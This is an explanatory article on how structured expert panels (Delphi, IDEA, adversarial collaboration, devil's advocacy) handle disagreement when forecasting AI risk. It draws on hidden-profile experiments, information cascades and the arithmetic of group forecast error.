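# When Structured Group Deliberation About AI Risk Produces Useful Disagreement

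## Disagreement in group forecasting and how it is measured

Group forecasting combines several people's estimates of the same uncertain quantity into one. Governments, companies and researchers use it when data are scarce, for instance to estimate when a technology will arrive or how likely a disaster is. The forecasters form a panel, and each cycle in which every member gives or revises an estimate is called a round. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, ran experiments on such panels in the 1960s. In the 2020s, others began asking panels about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. Members of these panels often disagree widely, and the methods for running a panel differ mostly in how they handle that disagreement.

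Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a panel of 272 experts online between September and November 2025 about how much harm various AI risks would do over the next five years. For each risk they knew well, members spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or comparable damage to things without a price, such as democratic norms. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers showed everyone the spread of answers and other members' anonymous written reasons.

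Two members of a panel like this could both put 20 per cent on catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks while one pictures a wave of fraud and extortion that costs companies 100 billion dollars and the other pictures an engineered pandemic. The first thinks such a pandemic is very unlikely because the hard part of making a pathogen is skilled laboratory work, a point the second has never considered. Because their forecasts match, nobody asks either of them to explain, and the objection never comes up. Saeri and colleagues recognised this danger in their own survey, where members may have had different routes to the same threshold in mind. They also found that members' overall severity scores clustered near the middle of the scale while their probabilities for the worst level diverged sharply, so a reader who saw only the medians would have thought the panel calmer than it was.

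A critique is a stated objection, with a reason, to a forecast, an assumption or a step in a scenario (a described sequence of future events). Disagreement is productive when it brings out a reason, fact or test that the group lacked and could use to improve its judgement. The point about laboratory work would qualify if the person who holds it told the group. Two people who only repeat their estimates of 5 per cent and 60 per cent are not disagreeing productively.

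In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) draw on philosophy and psychology to give two reasons why disagreement can bring out new information. First, someone who denies a claim is expected to give a reason and can expect one for the claim in return, so both sides share more evidence. Second, each side looks for support for its own view and looks harder for flaws in the other's. This divides the work and makes some use of people's reluctance to change their minds. They cite evidence that groups do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, when their members disagree. This evidence only partly applies to forecasting, because people can see that the answer to the puzzle is right once someone explains it, but no explanation can settle a forecast for 2030 in that way.

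Some disagreements have little to do with the future. When Saeri and colleagues asked who should deal with risks to the welfare of AI systems, members answered different questions, because some took the harm to fall on the AI systems and others on humans. Other disagreements, such as how much responsibility companies that supply computing power should bear, were largely about values, and more data would not resolve them.

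Three outcomes need separate measurement, since any of them can occur without the others. The first is whether members voice critiques, which an observer can count in a transcript or written comments. The second is whether anyone changes their mind, measured by the difference between first and last estimates. The third is whether the forecast becomes more accurate, which can't be measured until the outcome is known. Members can voice critiques without changing anyone's mind. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled agreeing in advance with Anne Treisman on an experiment to test his theory. The results matched her prediction, but he refused to accept that they refuted him, and by his account no minds changed. Estimates can also change without critique, as when a tired member adopts the group's figure at the end of a long meeting without having heard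 any argument for it.

### Four ways to run a panel

In free discussion, members talk until they settle on a figure or run out of time. In their review of the psychological literature, *Making better decisions in groups*, Bang and Frith (2017) rate this method highly for small groups under no time pressure. Arguing lets people examine the evidence behind each opinion, and a well-argued view tends to sway them more than one stated with great confidence. Members who cannot examine the evidence have to rely on cues such as rank, seniority and self-assurance.

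The Delphi method replaces a meeting with rounds of private questionnaires. Members answer, a facilitator returns a summary of the answers, and members answer again. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three defining features: nobody learns who gave which opinion, the organisers control the feedback members see between rounds, and a statistic such as the median represents the group's view. Modern versions often add each member's rationale, or written reasons for an estimate. Delphi's practitioners have not always agreed on its purpose. Olaf Helmer, who developed it at RAND, found that opinions usually converged but occasionally split into two camps. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* quotes him as counting such a split a success because it laid out the reasoning on each side. RAND's current manual, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically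 Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), instead describes the method as a way to develop consensus, which users then treat as a form of evidence.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) places a group discussion between two rounds of private estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. Members first study the question alone and estimate privately. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess, so that they consider both extremes before settling on a number. They then see how their answers compare with everyone else's and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Finally, they estimate again in private, and an analyst averages the results. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording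 and to share and test evidence, and Hemming and colleagues state that consensus is not its purpose. They also advise withholding background data until after the first estimates, because people anchor on the figures they are shown. The protocol began in Australian biosecurity work, and *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same four phases to doctors planning trials for rare diseases.

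Adversarial collaboration brings together people who already disagree. The University of Pennsylvania's *Adversarial Collaboration Project* lists three commitments, which it traces to Kahneman. Each side describes the other's position in terms the other accepts, the two sides design a test that both consider fair and that could change their minds, and they publish the result together whichever side it favours. The Alignment Forum's page on the method, *Adversarial collaboration*, adds a neutral arbiter for disputes and has each side say beforehand which results would change its view. Researchers have since adapted the method to AI risk, bringing together a group of sceptics and a group of worried forecasters.

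### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a panel member gives a 30 per cent chance that a certain AI company will report a serious security breach this year. If no report comes, the score is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If one does, the score is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

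A single Brier score means little, since events with a 30 per cent chance do happen. Averages over many questions are more informative. If the true chance of each event is 20 per cent, a forecaster who always answers 20 will average 0.16, and one who always answers 30 will average 0.17. The gap of 0.01 is the square of the ten-point error (0.1). In the long run, a forecaster's average score exceeds the best achievable score by the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. The same squared distance can measure the error of a whole panel.

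### What spread does to the group's error

An exact rule connects the panel's error to its members' errors:

squared error of the group average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) proves, for several forecasters facing one question, that the squared error of the group average equals the members' average squared error minus this variance. Each member's error is the error of the group average plus that member's difference from the average. When this sum is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term drops out because differences from a mean add up to zero, and rearranging what is left gives the rule. Machine-learning researchers call it the ambiguity decomposition, after a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. *Diversity is the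 Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no forecasts, with the outcome set at 0 or 1, which makes every term a Brier score or a variance.

If three members answer 10, 30 and 50 per cent and the true value is 20, their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The group's mean is 30, and the estimates lie 20, 0 and 20 points from it, so their variance is 266.7. The group's squared error is 366.7 minus 266.7, or 100, which matches the square of the ten-point gap between the mean and the true value.

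Now let them talk, and let all three move to 30.

| Estimates (true value 20) | Average squared error of members | Variance | Squared error of group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50 | 366.7 | 266.7 | 100 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 38, 38, 38 | 324 | 0 | 324 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 30, 50, 90 | 1,500 | 875 | 625 |

When the three members agree on 30, the spread disappears but the group's error is still 100, because their average was already 30 when they were forty points apart. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that a group has become more accurate. The members' average error did fall, from 366.7 to 100, and studies that measure only this can mislead. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) states that the change in members' average error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. In the third row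 of the table, everyone has settled on 38. Members' average error has fallen by 42.7 from 366.7, so a researcher who scored them one by one would report an improvement, even though the group's error has more than tripled.

Dalkey found that accuracy rose over successive rounds wherever he could check the answers, so agreement and accuracy can increase together. But when an organiser cannot check the answers, agreement is not enough to establish accuracy.

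More spread also does not always make a group more accurate. In the last row a fourth member joins and answers 90. The variance more than triples, but the group's error rises from 100 to 625 because the new member raises the average individual error by far more than the spread. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (Nobre and Fontanari, 2020) points out that the two terms on the right of the rule change together, so a group cannot raise one while holding the other fixed. In the study, 105 students guessed the number of sweets in a jar, and 139 others guessed the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. Across 10,000 smaller groups drawn at random from the jar guesses, there was almost no correlation between a group's spread and its error, and the strip guesses showed no useful correlation either. Skill at the task mattered a good deal more.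 The students' average was 1.8 per cent off for the strip and 28.4 per cent off for the book. The students were guessing about physical objects and had not conferred, so the results are little guide to the effects of argument, but they do show that a wide range of guesses is not a virtue in itself.

Averaging also does not remove an error that everyone shares. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* extends the rule to repeated forecasts by interchangeable forecasters, where the expected error includes the square of their common bias. If all the members have read the same alarming or reassuring report and lean ten points in its direction, adding a hundred more members who have read it will not reduce that bias, so the panel needs someone with a reason the others lack.

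### Why AI risk is a hard case

This arithmetic assumes that somebody eventually learns the true answer. Weather forecasters learn it the next day, but the most important questions about AI run to 2100 or beyond, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* includes forecasts for the next thousand years. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes superforecasters, people with a proven record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, as historically accurate on short-run questions. The 169 forecasters in the tournament it reports barely converged on AI. The evidence for the methods has the same limit. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that Delphi has generally beaten free discussion, but limits this claim to short-term forecasts and judgements of quantities.

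Comparing forecasters by their scores also takes many resolved questions. The two forecasters above, who always answer 20 and 30 per cent when the true probability is 20 per cent, differ in score by 0.01 on average, but luck affects the result of any one question much more than that. It would take roughly 250 independent questions of the same kind for the better forecaster's lead to reach two standard errors. Whether a catastrophe happens by 2030 is only one question, and nobody could score the forecasts if the event were human extinction.

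The worst outcomes have no base rate, meaning no record of how often they have happened before. When one group member puts the chance of such an outcome at 2 per cent and another at 40, past cases can't show which estimate is closer. Saeri and colleagues contrast cybercrime, which has a history that can partly anchor an estimate, with misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and dangerous capabilities, which have none. Members disagreed more about the risks without a history.

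A panel on AI risk must often judge its members' reasons without any score to go by. Members can check whether a claimed fact is true and whether it bears on the estimate as much as its author thinks. They can also ask each other for a crux, a question whose answer would be expected to change someone's forecast on the main question. Some cruxes resolve within months. In the imagined panel, a controlled trial of whether novices with an AI assistant can carry out difficult laboratory procedures would bear directly on the objection that nobody raised. The trial could not show whether 20 per cent was right, but members would learn whether one of the reasons behind the figure was sound.

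## Why members keep objections to themselves

In the imagined panel, the point about laboratory work stayed private because two forecasts matched, so nobody had a reason to ask. Members also keep objections to themselves for other reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another. Anonymity can help a member who is afraid of the boss, but not one who assumes everyone already knows the fact that would change the forecast.

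### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students at Miami University to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. Students read the profiles alone, handed them back and met in groups of four to decide. In some groups, every member had read the full profiles. In the others, each member had seen all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each person. Together, the four still held the full profiles, and the experimenters had warned them that others might know things they did not. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that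 each of them holds alone.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 per cent chose A. Of the 38 groups with split information, only seven (18 per cent) did, and each of those seven started with at least two members who preferred A. Discussion did not correct members' first impressions. In the version that made B look best, individual support for B rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent after it. After discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read.

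Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out more information, so they arranged the facts in 17 of the 38 groups to make two members lean towards candidate B and two towards C. Only 12 per cent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent of the groups that leaned towards B from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. Members who argued over two inferior candidates had little reason to mention what they knew about A.

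Objections can go unmentioned even when nobody is shy or afraid, partly because a fact that fewer members know has fewer chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know will come up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one member knows will come up 30 per cent of the time. Stasser and Titus add that members argue for the option they already prefer, so they tend to leave out facts that count against it.

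A panel on AI risk can end up in the same position without anyone designing it. Suppose four members have all read a report that gives three reasons to expect an AI-assisted attack on a power grid by 2030, and each knows from their own work a different reason why such an attack would fail. Each member weighs three reasons against one and gives a high probability. They then spend an hour discussing the report's three reasons and never learn that together they had four reasons to expect failure. If the report had been reassuring and the private reasons alarming, the panel would have underestimated the risk.

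Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, report two correlations from it. The quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how much of the privately held information the group brought out, but at only 0.25 with how far it concentrated its discussion on such information. Squared, these correlations correspond to about 31 and 6 per cent of the variation in decision quality. Groups that pool more facts may also be more careful in other ways, so the correlations do not prove that pooling alone improves decisions.

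One large experiment suggests that getting members to share more facts may not improve a group's decision. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 online groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. In some groups a large language model (LLM) prompted people to share what they knew, and these groups mentioned about three more facts, out of a possible 30, than unaided groups. They did not choose better, picking the best city 23 per cent of the time against 31 per cent for the unaided groups, a gap that chance could explain. Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its own members had mentioned. By this measure 60 per cent of the unaided groups should have picked the best city, about twice as many as did. The groups that should have picked it but didn't had discussed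 enough of the facts and still went with their first impression.

Hearing other people's preferences early makes this worse. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61 per cent of participants solved a hidden profile when they did not know the others' preferences, and 28 per cent did when they had seen them. Among face-to-face groups, 40 per cent succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 per cent when they began with preferences. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* offers an explanation without social motives, in which people fail to discount repetition and so give more weight to a fact they have heard five times than to an equally good one they have heard once.

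*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result from a hiring task given to 138 groups of three. Unaided groups reached the right answer 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for groups with an LLM that summarised, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives. The task may explain the difference from the city experiment. The hiring instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so once members had shared the facts, anyone could count them. People choosing a city had to decide for themselves how to weigh humidity against friendly residents. Forecasting AI risk is more like choosing the city, since no agreed rule converts the panel's facts into a probability, and a member who has voiced an objection may still have to argue for how much it should count.

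### Speaking in turn

Members can also lose information when they speak in turn. Suppose a panel has to say whether a safeguard on an AI model will hold or fail, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Each member has run a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. They announce their answers one after another without describing their tests, and all of them want to be right.

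The first speaker can only go by their own test. The second also follows their own test, because it either agrees with the first speaker's or leaves the evidence tied, and we assume that members follow their own test in a tie. Both answers therefore reveal what the speakers' tests showed. Now suppose that both say "hold" and the third speaker's test shows "fail". Each "hold" doubles the odds that the safeguard will hold and the "fail" halves them, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or two to one in favour of "hold". The third speaker says "hold", and would have said so whatever their own test showed. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's answer and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade.

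| First two speakers | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone after them gives the right answer |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 | The two answers cancel and the next speaker starts afresh |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone after them gives the wrong answer |

Since a split only restarts the process, a long line of speakers eventually settles on the right answer four times as often as on the wrong one, so it is wrong one time in five. Adding more speakers doesn't help. If 25 members wrote down their answers before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong only about 4 per cent of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of this research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), describes the result of a cascade as a complete blockage of learning.

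A cascade is also easy to break if members are in the habit of giving their evidence along with their answers, which takes no courage. Suppose the third speaker says "I would guess it holds, but my own test failed". The group now knows of two tests in favour and one against. The next member whose test failed sees a tie and follows their own result, so their answer carries information again.

People do not behave quite as the model predicts. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid participants to guess, in sequence, which of two urns a set of draws had come from. Cascades formed in most of the trials where the early guesses made it rational to follow them. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people in such experiments reason as the model assumes. They found little sign of it, and the simple rule "follow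 your own signal" explained their data much better. Following that rule protects a group because it keeps private evidence coming out. In the model, speakers also cannot explain themselves, so it fits a quick poll around the table better than a long discussion.

### Conforming and learning

Like later speakers in a cascade, a member may drop an objection after hearing the others and concluding that they know better. Psychologists call this informational influence. A member may also still believe the objection but keep quiet because disagreeing would be awkward or have bad consequences for them. This is normative influence, or pressure to conform.

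Solomon Asch's line experiment, from around 1950, is the best-known demonstration of conformity. As Bang and Frith describe it, groups of eight male students said in turn which of several lines matched a reference line. Seven were actors told to give a wrong answer, and the real participant always spoke last. Participants went along with the majority about 40 per cent of the time, even though they privately knew the right answer. They had little to learn from the others, because they could see the lines for themselves.

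Nobody can yet check the answer to a question about AI in 2030, so conformity and persuasion look alike from outside. Organisers can tell them apart by collecting private estimates. A member who says 10 per cent in the meeting but still writes 40 per cent privately afterwards has conformed, while one who also writes 10 per cent has been persuaded. An organiser who records only what people say aloud will count both as a change of mind.

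Panels exist partly so that members can learn from each other, so informational influence does harm mainly when members misjudge who knows most. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed the social psychology and concluded that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise. They also found that consensus strongly influences the final outcome, making it less accurate when a minority has a valid point. Both pressures persist to some degree even in Delphi, where members are anonymous. Bang and Frith add that less competent people tend to overrate their own ability, and that members of small groups gradually come to express the same level of confidence, so listeners soon learn very little from it.

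Rank can silence people who are sure of their facts. Bang and Frith cite plane crashes and surgical errors in which junior staff did not voice valid concerns, or senior staff ignored the concerns they raised. Encouraging juniors to speak would have helped only where they had stayed silent.

The penalty for objecting is often much milder than a reprimand. In another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, participants exchanged information with a fictitious partner and rated that partner more highly when the partner's facts supported what they already preferred. Participants who were praised for sharing agreeable facts went on to share more of them. A group can drift towards comfortable facts in this way without anyone being threatened, and this drift worsens the bias towards common knowledge.

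Members sometimes stay silent for reasons that have little to do with the objection itself. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) lists anxiety about dealing with strangers and the tendency to leave the work to others, which grows with group size. Every member contributed at least one new fact in only 39 per cent of Alsobay and colleagues' unaided groups, compared with 61 per cent of groups with the LLM facilitator, which often addressed quiet members by name. Being asked directly seems to be enough to get some people to contribute.

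### Groupthink

Popular accounts often attribute all of this to groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in the 1970s through his study of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In his account, members of a close-knit group want unanimity so badly that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. They become overconfident, and those with doubts keep quiet.

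Janis's account has weak experimental support. He started from decisions that had gone badly, which cannot show how often groups with the same habits decided well. Laboratory tests have not consistently reproduced the whole pattern, and close-knit groups have not reliably done worse than loose ones. One part of the account has better evidence. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups with a norm of critical thinking solved hidden profiles more often than groups with a norm of consensus.

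Stasser and Titus's results also offer a rival explanation for many supposed cases of groupthink. Their students were grouped at random for a single session, with no leader to please and no group loyalty to protect, yet most still ignored the best candidate. A poor unanimous decision is therefore not good evidence of groupthink. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) even hints that synchrony may help groups. In 44 groups of strangers, how closely members' heart rates synchronised during discussion predicted, with about 73 per cent accuracy, whether the group would solve a hidden profile. The researchers interpret this synchrony as a sign that members were engaged with each other. However, the sample was small, and synchronised heart rates are not the same as loyalty.

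### Colleagues who share an employer or a funder

Most of these experiments put strangers together for a short task with invented options. None tested people who work on AI risk, so any ranking of the causes of silence in their meetings is an inference.

The most likely cause is probably the tendency of groups to discuss what everyone already knows. This happens even among strangers who have nothing to fear from each other, and colleagues have far more in common to talk about, including the same papers, the same internal test results and last month's argument over the same scenario. However, colleagues also know each other's specialities. Nicholson and colleagues cite work by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum in which groups shared more information and made better decisions when it was clearer who knew what. A virologist will therefore usually be asked about viruses. The facts most likely to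 go unmentioned are those that nobody would think to ask for, such as what a policy analyst remembers from an earlier job in a laboratory.

Pressure to conform is probably less common in such a meeting but does more damage, because it suppresses objections on one side. At a company about to release a model, members may hesitate to say that the model is more dangerous than the draft assessment claims. At an institute whose grants exist to reduce AI risk, they may hesitate to say that a favourite catastrophe scenario is far-fetched. In either place the members' errors would lean the same way, so averaging their judgments would not remove them. If the most senior person also speaks first, a cascade can start from a single opinion, because the others may reasonably give that opinion more weight than their own.

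Sometimes members stay silent because they have no objection. Bang and Frith point out that people with similar backgrounds and sources reach similar conclusions even when they work separately. A team hired from the same few research groups may be candid and still miss a faulty step in a scenario, because no member has had a reason to doubt it.

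## Who sits on the panel and who argues against it

An organiser whose panel members all think alike can invite people who disagree or tell one member to argue the other side. Real disagreement worked better in the experiments that compared the two directly. But many teams have no real dissenter, so it also matters how much an appointed critic can help.

### Members who disagree from the start

Disagreement did not help groups find the best candidate in Stasser and Titus's experiment, possibly because there was less of it than the experimenters intended. They tried to create it by giving members different facts, but people who read the same facts do not all form the same preference, and a later recount found that members' preferences matched the plan in at most about a quarter of the groups. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006)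 instead handed out the facts, asked everyone for a private preference, and then used the answers to assign people to groups.

Their 447 participants, all students, acted as an airline's selection committee and chose a pilot from four candidates with ten attributes each. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student read only six attributes per candidate, which showed C with three good points and three bad and each rival with four good and two bad. The task was a hidden profile because no member could tell alone that C was best. In trial runs, 87 per cent of students who read everything chose C, compared with 11 per cent of those who read a partial set.

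After 25 minutes of study, the students gave back their sheets and wrote down which candidate they preferred. The experimenters then formed groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, in some they disagreed but were all wrong, and in some they disagreed and one member preferred C. For comparison, the members of 19 further groups had read all the facts.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
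|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Had read all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

In 46 groups, the members disagreed and were all wrong, so a vote could not have produced the right answer, but 12 of these groups found it by talking. It made no difference whether the members split two against one or three ways.

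Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous groups, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 54 per cent. In one unanimous group, members told each other whom they preferred and stopped without mentioning any facts. The extra discussion in groups that disagreed brought up candidates whom nobody had favoured. Unanimous groups mentioned 46 per cent of the facts about C, groups that disagreed without a supporter of C mentioned 58 per cent, and groups with a supporter mentioned 77 per cent. In the statistical analysis, how much groups said about C accounted for most of the differences in their success. C's supporters, who had no better information than anyone else and could not have proved their case alone, helped mainly by keeping the group talking about C.

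The benefit of having a member who was right is well supported. The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is less certain, because the gap between 7 and 26 per cent was barely statistically significant and the experimenters did not assign people to groups entirely at random. In an earlier experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, with three candidates, a lone dissenter made almost no difference. None of the unanimous groups solved that task, and only 5 per cent of the groups split two against one did. Half of the groups with three different preferences succeeded, but one member of each had to be right already because there were only three candidates. The facts in that task favoured the best candidate less strongly, so a group had to bring out more of them before the answer became clear. Forecasts of AI risk are probably closer to this harder case. The researchers also told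 their groups that a correct answer existed, and a panel on AI risk has no such assurance.

A dissenter who is wrong can improve the discussion and still make the group's average less accurate. Take the three members from the earlier example who answered 10, 30 and 50 per cent when the true value was 20, and add a fourth who answers 90. Suppose that arguing with the fourth member brings out a fact that moves the other three to exactly 20. The average is now 37.5, which is further from the truth than the original three's average of 30, but the median is 20. An organiser who invites people with extreme views for their arguments should therefore consider using the median, or at least report it beside the mean.

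Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend choosing members partly for their prior opinions. For a workshop on AI risk, the organiser could simply ask each person for a private estimate of the risk with the invitation, then seat high and low forecasters together. Job titles are a poor substitute for these estimates, because a virologist, an economist and a software engineer may seem like a varied panel but all put the risk at 5 per cent.

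### Devil's advocates and rival plans

Permanent teams cannot choose new members for every question, so some appoint a critic. Starting in 1587, for example, the Catholic Church had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood, sometimes by claiming that the reported miracles were fraudulent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person article in Spirituality & Health by a psychologist who studies dissent, describes this history and reports that the Church dropped the traditional post in 1983.

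Management researchers turned the devil's advocate role into a procedure and compared it with two others. In devil's advocacy, part of the group drafts a plan and the rest attack its assumptions and recommendations without having to suggest anything better. The group then revises the plan. In dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason introduced in 1969, the critics write a complete rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the whole group debates which assumptions to keep. In the consensus approach, members discuss a single plan until all of them can accept it.

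Suppose a panel predicts in its draft that companies' safeguards will stop almost all dangerous misuse of AI until 2030, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent. A devil's advocate would list ways the safeguards could fail. A team using dialectical inquiry would write a scenario in which they do fail, with its own sequence of events and probabilities. If the draft were alarming, the rival team would have to write a scenario in which little goes wrong and explain why. That is often harder, because people tend to describe a quiet future as one where nothing happens and leave out what would prevent the harm.

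Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in groups that worked on a business strategy problem. Groups that used either form of organised conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, and more willing to keep working together and to accept the group's decision.

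A follow-up study, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups that used either form of conflict produced significantly better work than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

Later experiments had mixed results on which form of conflict is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning task. The groups that used devil's advocacy took longer but produced better assumptions than those that used dialectical inquiry. This reverses the 1986 result. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports experiments in which final-year business students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry gave the best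 long-term positions and, contrary to earlier findings, left participants the most satisfied.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's. Devil's advocacy did better in experiments, while case studies and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad points out that managers led the work in the organisations but not in the experiments. A case study also usually lacks a comparison group, so it cannot show how well the same managers would have done with another method. Using either method probably matters more than which one is chosen. Devil's advocacy takes less work, since half the panel does not have to write a second plan.

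Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis supports appointing a critic. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, people who faced a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. In some such experiments, however, participants only read a critique and never argued with anybody, and Fjermestad found that results differed between active and passive participation.

Nearly all of these experiments measured the quality of plans, not the accuracy of forecasts. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989) measured accuracy in established work groups that forecast real sales. The groups used a dialectic procedure, consensus, Delphi or "Dictator", in which they chose the member whose forecasts they judged the most accurate. All four beat the average of the members' biased private forecasts. The first round of Delphi and the choice of member in Dictator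 improved accuracy the most, so the dialectic procedure helped but was not the best option. Colleagues who forecast sales see the results regularly and can learn who forecasts well, but a panel on AI catastrophe cannot choose its best forecaster in this way.

### Role-played and authentic dissent

The Spirituality & Health article explains why its author distrusts devil's advocates and describes two experiments that tested them. In an experiment begun in 1998, groups of four sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose an award for pain and suffering from eight bands, the highest of which was "over $525,000". Everyone's first choice was below $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were scripted. Two of the three always agreed with the participant.

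The experimenters varied only the role of the remaining member, person B. In one version, B agreed as well. In another, B sincerely argued for a high award. In a third, B made the same arguments, but participants knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their initial view.

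One possible explanation is that people discount an advocate who may not believe the argument. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore tested three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to hold the opposite opinion, and one known to believe the argument. In each case, an accomplice typed the same script while the group discussed a management problem for eight rounds. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter suggested more and better solutions. None of the three kinds of advocate raised the number or quality of solutions, and their effects did not differ.

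The most telling comparison is between the sincere advocate and the authentic dissenter. Everybody knew that both held the same opinion, and both made the same arguments. The only difference was that an experimenter had asked the sincere advocate to argue the position. The article suggests that listeners treat a role-player differently because someone acting a part cannot be persuaded. If that is right, a panel that asks its most sceptical member to play devil's advocate may weaken that member's objection.

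These experiments recorded thoughts and solutions, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues observe that more creative solutions are not always better. The scripts also prevented the advocates from answering questions or following up a weak reply. The strategy groups, by contrast, had to revise their plans after hearing the critique, which may be why devil's advocacy helped them. Someone who has to rewrite a paragraph in response to an objection cannot just think of reasons to ignore it.

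*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, compared real and role-played disagreement among 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. Groups of three had to make a choice and could look for more information first. The experimenters measured how much each group favoured information that supported its existing preference. Groups whose members really disagreed showed less of this bias than unanimous groups, and real disagreement reduced it more than a devil's advocate did. Overconfidence seems to explain part of the difference.

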